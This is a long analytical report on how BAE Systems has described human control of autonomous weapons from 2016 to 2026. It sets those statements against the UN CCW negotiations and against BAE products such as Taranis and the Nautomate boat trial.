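# BAE Systems on human control of autonomous weapons and international regulation

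## What human control of a weapon means, and how the UN talks work

BAE Systems is Britain's largest arms company. It builds nuclear submarines, warships, armoured vehicles, artillery and military electronics, makes large parts of the Typhoon fighter, and owns 37.5% of the European missile maker MBDA. It employs more than 100,000 people and sells roughly £30 billion of goods and services a year, mostly in the United States and Britain, whose governments are its two biggest customers. The company develops weapons that do more and more by themselves, and it says that people must stay in charge of decisions to use lethal force.

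Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the name "lethal autonomous weapons", and have not agreed whether a treaty should limit them. Nearly everyone in those talks favours human control, but they disagree about what a person has to do, and at what point in an attack, to count as having control.

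### The steps of an attack

Take a missile battery that guards an airfield, with a small armed drone flying towards it. Six things happen between the drone's appearance and its destruction:

1. Detect: a radar picks up a moving object.
2. Identify: software, or an operator at a screen, works out whether the object is an enemy drone, a friendly one, a light aircraft or a flock of birds.
3. Select: out of everything on the screen, the operator or the software picks this object as the one to attack.
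4. Authorise: the operator or the software gives permission to fire.
5. Fire: the launcher releases a missile.
6. Guide to impact: the missile steers itself onto the drone.

Machines have handled detection and final guidance for decades, and few people object to that. The dispute is about the middle of the list.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. The battery marks the drone as hostile, recommends a missile and waits. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or unsure, the battery fires with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. With a human out of the loop, the crew switches the battery on and it attacks whatever meets its criteria, with nobody in a position to stop it. A battery with a human on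 the loop is already an autonomous weapon system in the sense above, because it needs no further human action to attack.

### Why the labels settle less than they seem to

One problem is that the operator may have little time to decide. Suppose the radar picks up the drone 20 kilometres away, flying at 180 kilometres an hour. The operator has between six and seven minutes, which is enough to look through a camera and telephone air traffic control. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would give the operator 80 seconds. If thirty drones arrived together at the first drone's speed, the operator would have about 13 seconds for each. The operator is in the loop in all of these cases, but in the last it is hard to see what the operator can do except agree with the software.

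Human control also depends on what the person approves. An operator may choose one target, such as a particular drone. A commander may instead choose a type of target, such as any object of a certain size and speed that approaches the airfield, or only an area and a time, letting the battery attack anything that flies through a given block of sky between midnight and four. In all three cases, a company or ministry could truthfully say that a person authorised the use of force. But an operator who chooses one drone knows what the missile will hit, while a commander who chooses a block of sky relies on the software to distinguish an air ambulance from a target.

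The labels also describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Many air-defence systems have both a manual and an automatic mode, so the same battery can have a person in the loop in one mode and on the loop in the other.

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 to address what the labels miss. It requires a person to understand the weapon and its setting well enough to judge and limit each use of force. The battery's operator would need to know what the software classifies as a drone, how often it is wrong and what else is in the air, and be able to cap the area, the duration and the number of shots. Meeting this standard doesn't depend only on whether a person is in the loop. An operator who is in the loop but has 13 seconds per target may well fail it. A commander who sets only an area and a time might meet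 it if the area is empty sea and the time is ten minutes.

"Meaningful" human control has no set threshold, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same battery is under it. The same is true of proportionality, which armies already have to apply. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and someone has to answer for any failure to do so. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told reporters for NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." Several governments, including Britain's, prefer looser wording under which the human role varies with the weapon and the situation.

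### How the talks work

States hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a general framework and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. One of them, agreed in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people. Most supporters of new law have wanted a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. The members include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Britain. Any CCW rule would have the agreement of the countries best able to build these weapons, but needing their agreement also makes a rule hard to reach.

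Member states decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has held the formal talks. Under its latest mandate, set in 2023, the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of member states. This wording left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so states that wanted opposite things could both agree to draft its elements. The group met for ten days a year. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations argued.

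Only states make decisions in the UN talks. Campaigners and humanitarian bodies can attend, speak and circulate papers, but they cannot block a decision. The UN list of participants at the one-day meeting in November 2025 includes the ICRC, Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots (an international coalition of campaign groups), but no arms company. A company such as BAE can try to influence the outcome by advising governments or making its views public.

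The leading proposal for a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but its supporters disagree about which to ban. A narrow version would ban weapons that armies cannot use in line with existing humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so this would mostly clarify the law. In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) went further, proposing to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and to confine the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A bridge or a lorry becomes a military objective only through its location or use, which sensors are bad at recognising. The airfield battery would probably remain legal under either version, with limits on how its crew uses it. A drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them without a person's approval would be illegal under the ICRC's version however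 accurate it was, but under the narrow version only if it could not tell soldiers from civilians well enough.

### What states decided in 2026

The experts held their last two sessions in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then more than 70 states supported the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year before, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

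The report contains the first description of these weapons that all the member states have accepted: a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by an operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination, which tied the description to parts that a weapon needs to work. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and the nearest launcher fires, the new wording may cover the sensor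 and the computer too, simply because they can contribute. States might then have to put such equipment through the legal review required for new weapons, which would matter to a company that sells radars and command software as well as guns.

If the airfield battery only ever destroys drones with nobody aboard, it arguably falls outside the description, even in automatic mode, because the description refers to "loss of life". If it could also bring down a crewed aircraft, the words "capable of" seem to include it.

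The experts agreed on a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. In den Bosch presented this to a preparatory meeting a few days later, along with measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called the result "monumental". Austria's delegate said it fell well below expectations, after a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase does not demand constant, direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript, from the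 expert session itself. The agreed words therefore allow a person in the loop, a person on the loop, and perhaps less than that. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The Review Conference, the larger CCW meeting that opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide whether to negotiate one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines, as NPR reported. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegations got round its veto by meeting informally.

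*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By his account, a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed alternatives to every operative part of the proposal. Overnight on Friday, its supporters made repeated concessions, moving from a "protocol" to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly would not accept "negotiate" or the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

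Løvold is not neutral, but the news agencies describe the same result. The 128 states will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, by consensus, and the expert group will report back in 2028. Stanciuc notes that the decision neither mentions a legally binding instrument nor rules one out. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" while granting that the glass could look half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

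Russia and the United States took most of the blame for resisting binding rules, but two unnamed EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted them. "Resisted" could mean anything from refusing outright to preferring softer wording.

### The General Assembly and other routes

The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, so no state can veto them, but they are not binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. The second resolution set up informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW. In resolution 80/57, from 2025, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations".

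These votes show how many governments want some kind of rules. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular treaty, because a state can vote for a resolution urging talks and then oppose a ban during them. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but that will no longer happen.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Russia's delegate had told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September that using another forum would be counterproductive. Groups of willing states have done so before, negotiating a ban on landmines in 1997, after the CCW produced only weak rules on them, and a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, after it produced none. Britain has joined both bans, but the United States and Russia have joined neither.

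## What BAE said about human control, 2016 to 2020

### Davos, January 2016

On 21 January 2016 Roger Carr, then BAE's chairman, joined a World Economic Forum panel in Davos on what would happen if robots went to war. The other speakers were Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief until 2015; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Alan Winfield, a robotics engineer at the University of the West of England. The session was broadcast live, but the World Economic Forum's listing, *What If* (2016), has no recording, so this report relies on people who watched it for what Carr said.

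Carr spoke against weapons that fight without people, so forcefully that he surprised campaigners. *Experts on killer robots at Davos*, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots) posted the next day with the year misprinted as 2015, quotes him as saying that such weapons would be "devoid of responsibility" and have "no emotion or sense of mercy". He also worried that a destructive weapon might malfunction with nobody able to control it. His answer was "the umbilical link, man to machine", through which a person decides when to deploy the weapon and can also stop it, and he thought the two equally important. Sailhan (2016), in *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum*, a report for the news agency AFP, quotes him most fully.

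The airfield battery in automatic mode meets both of Carr's conditions as long as somebody who can switch it off is watching, so the conditions require only a human on the loop. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, reported that he favoured keeping humans in the loop. He may well have meant that a person should approve each attack, but the words AFP quoted don't require that.

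The difference matters for Carr's exchange with Russell. Russell asked the audience to imagine tens of millions of small armed drones killing, say, every man of a certain age in one city. He said a programme with Manhattan Project-style funding could develop such a swarm in 18 to 24 months. His argument was mostly about how few people an attacker would need. According to *Experts discuss killer robots in Davos, Switzerland* (Coronado, 2016), he said that a million machine guns could wipe out New York only with a million soldiers to carry them and five million people to support the soldiers, whereas one person could order a million drones to do it. Coronado's article is an amateur write-up of the session and so a weaker source than AFP.

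Carr called the scenario "extreme". According to Coronado, he replied that autonomous technology already exists without taking responsibility away from individuals, and that "there is no anonymity when a person presses the button". But a person also presses the button in Russell's scenario, and the danger is that one person is enough. An umbilical link would help only if a person had to approve every attack, because a million attacks would then need a million approvals and the attacker would again need an army. If the link only lets a person start and stop the swarm, one person can launch it and choose not to stop it.

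Carr also warned against machines that would choose for themselves "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight". The Conversation took this as an objection to machines that make up their own targeting rules, rather than those that apply rules written by people. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, applies written rules. Once the crew has switched it on, it can fire unless somebody presses the abort button. If The Conversation's reading is right, Carr's objection did not cover Phalanx. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported a broader objection. In its account, Carr defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that identifies and selects a target, adjusts its behaviour if necessary and fires, all without human intervention, and he said that BAE and the British government both believed removing the human was "fundamentally wrong". Phalanx in automatic mode comes close to that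 definition. Neither phrase is strong evidence of which machines Carr objected to, because he was speaking on a stage and may not have had the distinction in mind.

The accounts differ on whether the panellists supported a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that they all agreed on the need for swift diplomacy to negotiate a "legally-binding instrument" against weapons outside human control. It would have been remarkable for BAE's chairman to support this, and no other account reports it. Sailhan quotes Carr on morality and the umbilical link, and attributes the remarks on diplomacy to Kane. In TechNewsWorld's *Panel*, the speakers stress the need for human operators. Coronado wrote that everybody wanted "some sort of ban or regulation", which could mean almost anything. The Independent's *Delegates at Davos held a meeting about the dangers* comes closest to the campaign's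 account, with agreement on "swift diplomatic action", but that wording is the campaign's own, and the article also treats the campaign as the panel's organiser. Its reporter was probably working from the campaign's post.

The details in that post don't support its summary either. Kane, not Carr, explained how states could add a protocol to the CCW. Carr said several times that "a line needs to be drawn", because others would use such weapons irresponsibly. He estimated that some 40 countries were working on the technology, which gave The Next Web its headline, *40 countries are working on killer robots* (2016). The campaigners knew of six and wished he would say how he had counted. He complained that lawmakers don't fully understand the problem, and recommended educating them about the risks. There is no quotation in which Carr asks for a treaty, and the line he wanted could also be a national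 law or a ministry's purchasing rules. Perhaps nobody on the panel spoke against a treaty and the campaigners took that for agreement.

### From "in control" to "input" and back

BAE Systems' *Human+* (October 2016) sets out the company's general view of people and machines. It begins with the fear that automation will destroy jobs, and with BAE's belief that technology will enhance people instead of replacing them. Its one weapons example is an uncrewed "wingman" that flies ahead of a crewed aircraft into danger while the pilot behind stays in charge of the mission and the weapons. The human's role in that example is clear enough, but the general principle is vaguer. BAE favoured giving machines the tasks they can do more effectively, while humans "must remain in control" and should go on taking "the big strategic decisions". Unlike the decision to defend an airfield, judging whether a dot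 on the radar is a drone or an air ambulance is not strategic, and it is the sort of task a machine might come to do more effectively.

BAE used its strongest wording of these years in 2018, in a reply to Facing Finance, a German campaign group that looks at which banks finance arms makers. The group's *Dirty Profits 7* (2019) prints the reply. BAE wrote that "there should always be a 'human in the loop'" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force, and that it firmly believed humans "must always be in charge" of such decisions. The reply explicitly covers lethal force, whereas two years earlier BAE had written about strategy. It also uses "human in the loop", the usual term for a weapon that waits for human approval, but doesn't define it, so a reader can't tell whether the person approves an attack on one drone or on everything in a block of airspace.

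BAE made a softer statement in October 2019, when it answered a survey by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. BAE confirmed that it was not developing or making lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them. It wrote that it supported "our customers' view" that the use of force needs "human input". *Slippery Slope*, PAX's report on the survey (Slijper, 2019), objects that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control". The objection is a good one. A commander who sets the battery to shoot objects of a certain size and speed, and then goes to bed, has given input over the use of force, but few people would say that the commander is in control of it while asleep.

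The words "our customers' view" weaken the sentence further, because BAE was now endorsing a belief held by its customers, who could change their minds, rather than stating its own belief as it had in 2018. Carr had said something similar at Davos, where, according to The Conversation, he explained that his role was to build equipment to governments' specifications. In 2019 BAE also repeated its 2016 denial that autonomous technology meant losing command or abdicating responsibility, but left out its earlier denial that it meant "the removal of the individual".

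The softer wording looks more like loose drafting than a change of mind. It came in an email to a campaign group, and the 2016 wording was still in use, since Slijper quotes it as BAE's vision in the same report. In December 2020 BAE's technology director, Dave Short, returned to the earlier wording. Writing about a debate on autonomy at the Royal Academy of Engineering, Short (2020), in *Opportunities in autonomy*, said BAE's position was always to have a "human in the loop" for key decisions, including lethal force. This repeats the 2018 sentence almost word for word, but leaves out the one about humans being in charge. Still, a company with one written policy to copy from would be less likely to vary its wording in this way.

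Short also discussed why machines are hard to trust. An airbag responds to a crash the same way every time, but a driverless car meets situations that nobody defined in advance, so engineers can't always predict what it will do. Short pointed out that people are unpredictable too, and that we trust them anyway because of their past performance, their training and the safeguards around them. Machines could earn trust in the same way. If that argument works for cars, it's not obvious why lethal force should still need a person no matter how good a machine's record becomes. Carr gave a moral reason for requiring a person, which was that a machine can't be responsible or merciful, but Short gave no reason.

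### The PAX survey

Slijper approached 50 arms companies, starting with those in the top 20 of two industry rankings and adding others that made drones, robots or similar equipment. Slijper asked each company whether it was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components, and whether it had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons. Eleven companies responded, and eight of them answered the questions. Northrop Grumman was the only American company to respond, and emails to four of the largest Chinese producers bounced.

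The ranking covered all 50 companies, including the silent ones, and used three criteria:

- whether the company was developing technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons;
- whether it worked on increasingly autonomous weapons;
- whether it had committed itself not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons.

Four companies were rated "best practice": Leonardo of Italy, Milrem of Estonia, QinetiQ of Britain and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo. Another 16 were of "medium concern" and 30 of "high concern". By these rules BAE falls in the medium group, because it was working on relevant technology but replied to the survey. If it had not replied, it would have been of high concern. Of the world's five largest arms producers, Slijper names Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon as high concern, and says BAE and Northrop Grumman have a "less clear position" than the four best-practice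 companies.

The ratings depend at least as much on what companies told PAX as on what they build. PAX had little choice, because much of the technical information is not public, and Slijper declines to draw conclusions from how autonomous particular products seem. A company could therefore improve its rating by giving PAX a better reply. Leonardo reached the top group with a reply that accepted a human on the loop as well as in the loop, while BAE, which had specified a human "in the loop" to Facing Finance a year earlier, was rated lower.

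BAE's denial answered a question from PAX, which had defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". Under that definition, a company can honestly say it makes none even if its weapons select and attack targets by themselves, as long as it thinks the people who launch them have enough control.

The Brimstone missile shows how broadly "human in the loop" can be interpreted. Slijper lists it among BAE's examples because BAE part-owns its maker, MBDA. In one mode, as Facing Finance describes, an operator picks out the target. In the other, the crew gives the missile an area and a type of target, and after launch it searches for a match and attacks it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Slijper cites, classed the dual-mode version as fully autonomous after launch. BAE could reply that MBDA is a separate company,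 or that the crew exercises control by choosing the area and the moment. Both replies are reasonable, but under the second, "human in the loop" no longer means that a person approves the target.

### Taranis

Critics repeatedly discussed Taranis, an experimental stealth drone. Burt (2018) describes it in most detail in *Off the Leash*, a study for the campaign group Drone Wars UK. BAE led the project, which began in 2006 and cost more than £200 million, with the Ministry of Defence and industry each paying half. Test flights began in Australia in 2013. Taranis was a demonstrator for technology that later aircraft might use and was not scheduled for production.

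Taranis could fly in three ways. For take-off, landing and general flying, it followed set waypoints, like an airliner on autopilot, and an operator could take over manually if something unexpected happened. In autonomous mode, which it used to look for targets, it plotted its own route within limits that people had set. "It does think for itself, it will navigate, and it will search for targets," BAE's lead flight-test engineer, Jon Wiggall, told the magazine Flight Global. According to BAE's promotional material, Taranis searches the area and picks out individual targets, mission command verifies them, and a human operator approves the attack. Slijper also reports that a human operator gives this approval. Of the six steps in an attack, software therefore handled detection and much of identification and selection, while a person handled authorisation.

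In June 2016, less than five months after Carr spoke at Davos, the Daily Express interviewed Clive Marrison, BAE's programme manager for Taranis. Marrison thought it "highly likely" that Britain's rules of engagement, the instructions on when its forces may fire, would continue to require a human to decide on targets. But "the Rules of Engagement could change," Marrison added, and the project was going ahead on the basis that the customer might one day require an autonomous strike capability.

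Burt and Facing Finance go further and report that Taranis could already identify and attack targets autonomously. The evidence for this is thin. Burt hedges with "reportedly" and "appears", and the main support is Marrison's interview, which was about what a customer might want later. The interview is good evidence for the narrower claim that the operator had the final say because British rules required it, and that BAE was allowing for the possibility that they would stop requiring it. That fits "our customers' view" better than "must always be in charge".

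A stealth drone deep in hostile territory depends on a satellite link, which can fail in combat, so someone has to decide beforehand what the aircraft will do if that happens. Flying home would keep a human in the loop but abandon the mission, while carrying on and attacking would remove the human when the fighting is hardest. The Conversation asked in 2016 whether Taranis would loiter, return to base or defend itself if it lost the link, and found no clear answer.

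### A view and a rule

QinetiQ, which had worked with BAE on the autonomous parts of Taranis, gave PAX a different kind of reply. Its ethics committee had written a group-wide policy on unmanned systems, which its main board had approved. Slijper quotes a spokesperson as saying that the policy prohibits developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention".

BAE told PAX what it thought about weapons, while QinetiQ described a rule about what its staff may build. An auditor could find breaches of QinetiQ's rule by checking whether each of the company's projects could fire with nobody intervening. Because the rule covers any weapon "capable" of this, an air-defence battery with an automatic mode would seem to break it even if every customer promised to leave the battery in manual. BAE could sell the same battery and still believe that there should always be a human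 in the loop, because the customer chooses the mode.

QinetiQ's rule is also weak, because "human intervention" is nearly as loose as "human input", and someone could argue that switching the battery on is an intervention. PAX wanted companies to make meaningful human control part of how they design weapons. Slijper says this would involve having an ethics committee assess each new project and writing contracts, including those with defence ministries, that forbid using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. These steps would at least leave documents that an outsider could ask to see. BAE may have had internal rules like this in 2019, but when PAX asked about its policy, it answered that it supported its customers' view.

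One can defend BAE on the grounds that elected governments decide what weapons a country needs, and it would be odd for a manufacturer to overrule them by contract. But QinetiQ, a former part of the Ministry of Defence that runs test ranges for it under a 25-year agreement, depends on the same customer and still adopted a prohibition. Other companies also committed to less than QinetiQ did. Northrop Grumman denied developing such weapons but admitted that it had no policy specifically about them. The chief executive of Thales, the French arms company, had told journalists in January 2019 that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots", yet Thales answered the survey with general principles about trustworthy AI.

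### No stated position on a treaty

BAE appears to have made no public statement in these years for or against a treaty on autonomous weapons. The subject is absent from the 2016 vision, the published reply to Facing Finance, the answers to PAX and Short's post. Carr's remark about drawing a line is the closest to a position. PAX wanted governments to agree a binding ban, but neither of its survey questions asked companies whether they did too, so BAE's silence on the subject there wasn't a refusal to answer.

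Industry can take a side on this, as the BDI, the main association of German industry, did in early 2019. It stated in a position paper that a machine must not make the final decision to use a weapon against humans. It also called on the German government to push for a binding ban, which Slijper thought was rather unusual for such a broad association. The ban would cover only weapons used against people, so the airfield battery could still shoot down drones by itself.

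## How BAE describes and builds autonomy in weapons, 2021 to 2026

### The House of Lords inquiry

At the end of January 2023 the House of Lords set up the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. BAE submitted written evidence. On 8 June the committee heard Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser who sat on BAE's board. He declared this interest and said he was not appearing as a director, so his answers in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) show how one BAE director thinks about the subject, but they are not the company's position.

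Lord Hamilton, a member of the committee, suggested that "autonomous" means without human intervention, so an autonomous system with a human in the loop is a contradiction. Sedwill largely agreed. In his view, people intervene by setting the rules of engagement and deciding when to use a system, and "once engaged, the systems will be autonomous". He gave the example of a swarm of hypersonic drones, which would arrive too fast for people to deal with directly. He said a defensive system might respond entirely by itself, as long as it could reliably tell friend from foe. For attack, he wanted "much closer human control, making choices about the systems that are deployed".

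That last phrase is loose, because a commander can choose which system to deploy and still let it pick its own targets. Sedwill was speaking off the cuff and may have meant something stricter. His view of defence is clearer, but it is hard to reconcile with BAE's 2018 statement that there should always be a human in the loop for lethal force, unless shooting down missiles and drones with no one aboard doesn't count as lethal.

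Sedwill worried more about automating a whole command system than about any single weapon. He thought a British missile shield that identified threats and launched interceptors by itself would be a different kind of step. He wanted such systems to have core code that nobody could amend, to keep them within their orders. States might verify one another's code, perhaps using a second AI to audit it, much as inspectors used to count missiles. He thought arms control agreements would probably have a role, and preferred adapting existing ones to giving the job to a new international AI regulator, though he said he hadn't thought much about the regulator.

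Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a robotics researcher who had worked at the Ministry of Defence, testified beside him. He doubted that testing could ever provide such a guarantee, because the number of possible situations is infinite. Mathematical proof that a program does one thing and nothing else might, but in 2023 he considered such proof an emerging discipline.

### Delegated authority

BAE's group technology director, Robert Merryweather, gave a much more detailed account of control in BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), published on 10 September. His example is a team of drones looking for mobile air-defence vehicles that threaten a brigade's advance. An operator tells the team to find threats in an area, recommend the safest opportunity to destroy them, and get into position. Four kinds of software then share the work:

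1. Reflexes handle anything that needs a near-instant response, such as avoiding a collision or obeying an urgent human command.
2. Tactical reasoning handles events as they come up. If a radio picks up an unfamiliar transmission, one drone moves to hear it better and another goes to take a look.
3. Mission planning keeps revising the whole operation, balancing the drones' endurance, what their sensors can cover and how well they can communicate.
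4. A governance layer checks every proposed action, from whichever level it comes, against the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geographical limits.

In the example, the drones find a target, work out a route, choose which of them should strike and calculate the chance of success, then stop. Merryweather writes that the team "knew the next decision wasn't its own to make", meaning that the strike needed a person's permission and did not have it.

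The governance layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output, as with the airbag in Dave Short's 2020 post. At the Lords hearing, Lord Browne had raised the case of a learning system whose output for the same question might change from one day to the next. Putting a predictable check on such software is a sensible response to that worry, and it resembles Sedwill's unamendable code. Engineers can test whether the check ever lets through a strike that nobody has approved, even though they can't list everything a neural network might output.

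The check still depends on the information it receives. There is a record of whether an operator has approved an attack on target 14, but identifying target 14 as a military vehicle requires judgement. If image-recognition software gets this wrong, the governance layer will apply its rules correctly but to a misidentified object. Rules of engagement often depend on judgements like this, such as whether somebody shows hostile intent.

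In Merryweather's example, the drones detect, identify and select targets, which are three of the six steps in an attack, and a person authorises the strike. But he doesn't make this a general rule. Human authorisation is one item in a list of constraints, and somebody has to decide what the list requires on each mission. If a commander permitted the drones to attack any air-defence vehicle in a certain valley until midnight, the governance layer would check the place, vehicle type and time, and allow the strike. The model would have worked as designed without anyone approving the particular target. Merryweather wants systems that "always leave the right decisions in human hands", but he doesn't say which decisions those are or use the phrase "human in the loop".

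Merryweather's comparison with the chain of command doesn't settle the matter either. He argues that a human drone operator also works within limits and refers some decisions upwards, and that a machine's authority follows "exactly the same principle". But armies routinely delegate lethal decisions. A sentry under fire, for example, can shoot back without asking headquarters. If the principle is the same, it gives no reason to withhold that permission from a machine. One obvious reason to withhold it is that a sentry who shoots the wrong person can face a court martial, which was roughly Roger Carr's point at Davos about machines and responsibility. Merryweather promises that BAE's systems will be "accountable" but doesn't say who would answer for a mistake.

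### The American subsidiary's account

BAE's American subsidiary describes autonomy with fewer reservations. On an undated page about "autonomous engagement", BAE Systems, Inc. writes that completely autonomous capability "removes the technological need" for people in or on the loop. It says this makes sense because people can't decide and communicate within the few seconds that terminal homing allows.

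This can be read as harmless, because machines have long handled terminal homing, the guidance step at the end of an attack, with little controversy. The subsidiary also defines autonomous engagement as based on "specific targets or aim designations chosen by human operators". A technological need is also different from a legal or moral one, so BAE could build a missile that needs no human approval to function and still insist that a person approve every launch.

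The rest of the passage is harder to read that way. The subsidiary acknowledges "ethical considerations" about pushing human decisions further out of the loop, but argues that the Pentagon and its allies must weigh them against Chinese and Russian work on AI-directed weapons. Few people have ethical worries about terminal homing, so this must be about who chooses and approves targets. BAE's British statements said that a human should "always" be in the loop, whereas its American subsidiary weighs the human role against what rivals are doing.

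The idea that people choose the targets is also somewhat loose, because the subsidiary allows them to choose a "group of targets". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The missile selects nothing if an operator picks out one tank, but it may have to select a tank itself if the operator picks a column of them. According to the subsidiary, the Pentagon has long classified such weapons as semi-autonomous or not autonomous, since a person chose the group. The definition proposed in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) would probably classify them as autonomous, because it covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input", and a choice made before launch is not contemporaneous.

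The subsidiary's examples apply the idea even more broadly. One is the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, BAE's own guided rocket, which flies towards a laser spot that a person has aimed at the target. Another is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an experimental American munition meant to search an area and attack the vehicles it recognised. Human choice means something very different for the two weapons, because a person picks the rocket's target while the munition was meant to find its own.

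The British and American accounts would lead to different decisions, though they don't strictly contradict each other. An engineer who followed the 2018 statement would refuse to build a weapon that attacked people without anyone's approval, but one who followed the American page would have no reason to refuse.

BAE Systems' *Human Rights Statement 2026* (2026) contains no group-wide rule that could settle which account applies, and it doesn't mention autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence or human control. Its passage on products covers export licences, internal controls over what BAE sells and to whom, and product safety, meaning the risk of "unintentional harm". Those internal controls might include a rule on autonomy, but the statement doesn't describe one. The statement applies only to activities under BAE's full and direct control, which excludes MBDA. In ventures that BAE part-owns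 but doesn't control, its board representatives are supposed to encourage similar standards.

### The Nautomate boat trial

BAE's Nautomate is a control system that lets a boat navigate, avoid collisions and carry out missions without a crew. In November 2026 BAE reported a trial of the system on a 14-metre Omani-built fast boat that can reach 60 knots and was not designed to run autonomously. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes two scenarios.

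In the first test, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and chased it. The second test added a remotely operated gun. Nautomate took control of the gun and fired only after a human operator had identified the target as a threat and authorised the attack. The authorisation covered only that target. BAE reported direct hits from about one kilometre. A highly trained former Royal Marine, operating the same gun by hand, had to come within about 500 metres to do as well. Nautomate also used less ammunition. BAE repeated the live firing on a second day.

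The firing scenario meets the strict definition of a human in the loop. A person made the most important judgement, whether the other boat was hostile, and approved an attack on that boat alone. The software kept the gun on target, which people do badly from a boat bouncing across waves at speed.

Better aim could leave more time for human judgement. An attacking boat moving at 60 knots takes about 32 seconds to cover a kilometre and 16 to cover half a kilometre. If a gun protecting an anchored ship is effective at a kilometre, its operator has time to look again before firing. If it is effective only at half a kilometre, the operator has to decide earlier in the approach or risk having no time to shoot. The gain disappears if the navy uses the extra range to fire sooner, when the boat is still hard to make out on camera.

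In the first scenario, Nautomate had already identified a threat vessel without help, so the human step in the second may have been a choice about how to run the trial more than a limit of the technology. BAE's 2026 sales brochure, *Nautomate*, ranks autonomy from level 0, with a crew aboard, to level 4, at which a vessel carries out complex missions "without need for human oversight". BAE says it specialises in levels 3 and 4, including for missions "where communications may be compromised". The levels describe how the vessel is run, so a boat could sail at level 4 with a gun that stays locked until somebody approves a shot. But the brochure also offers remotely operated weapons as a payload and doesn't specify who authorises fire.

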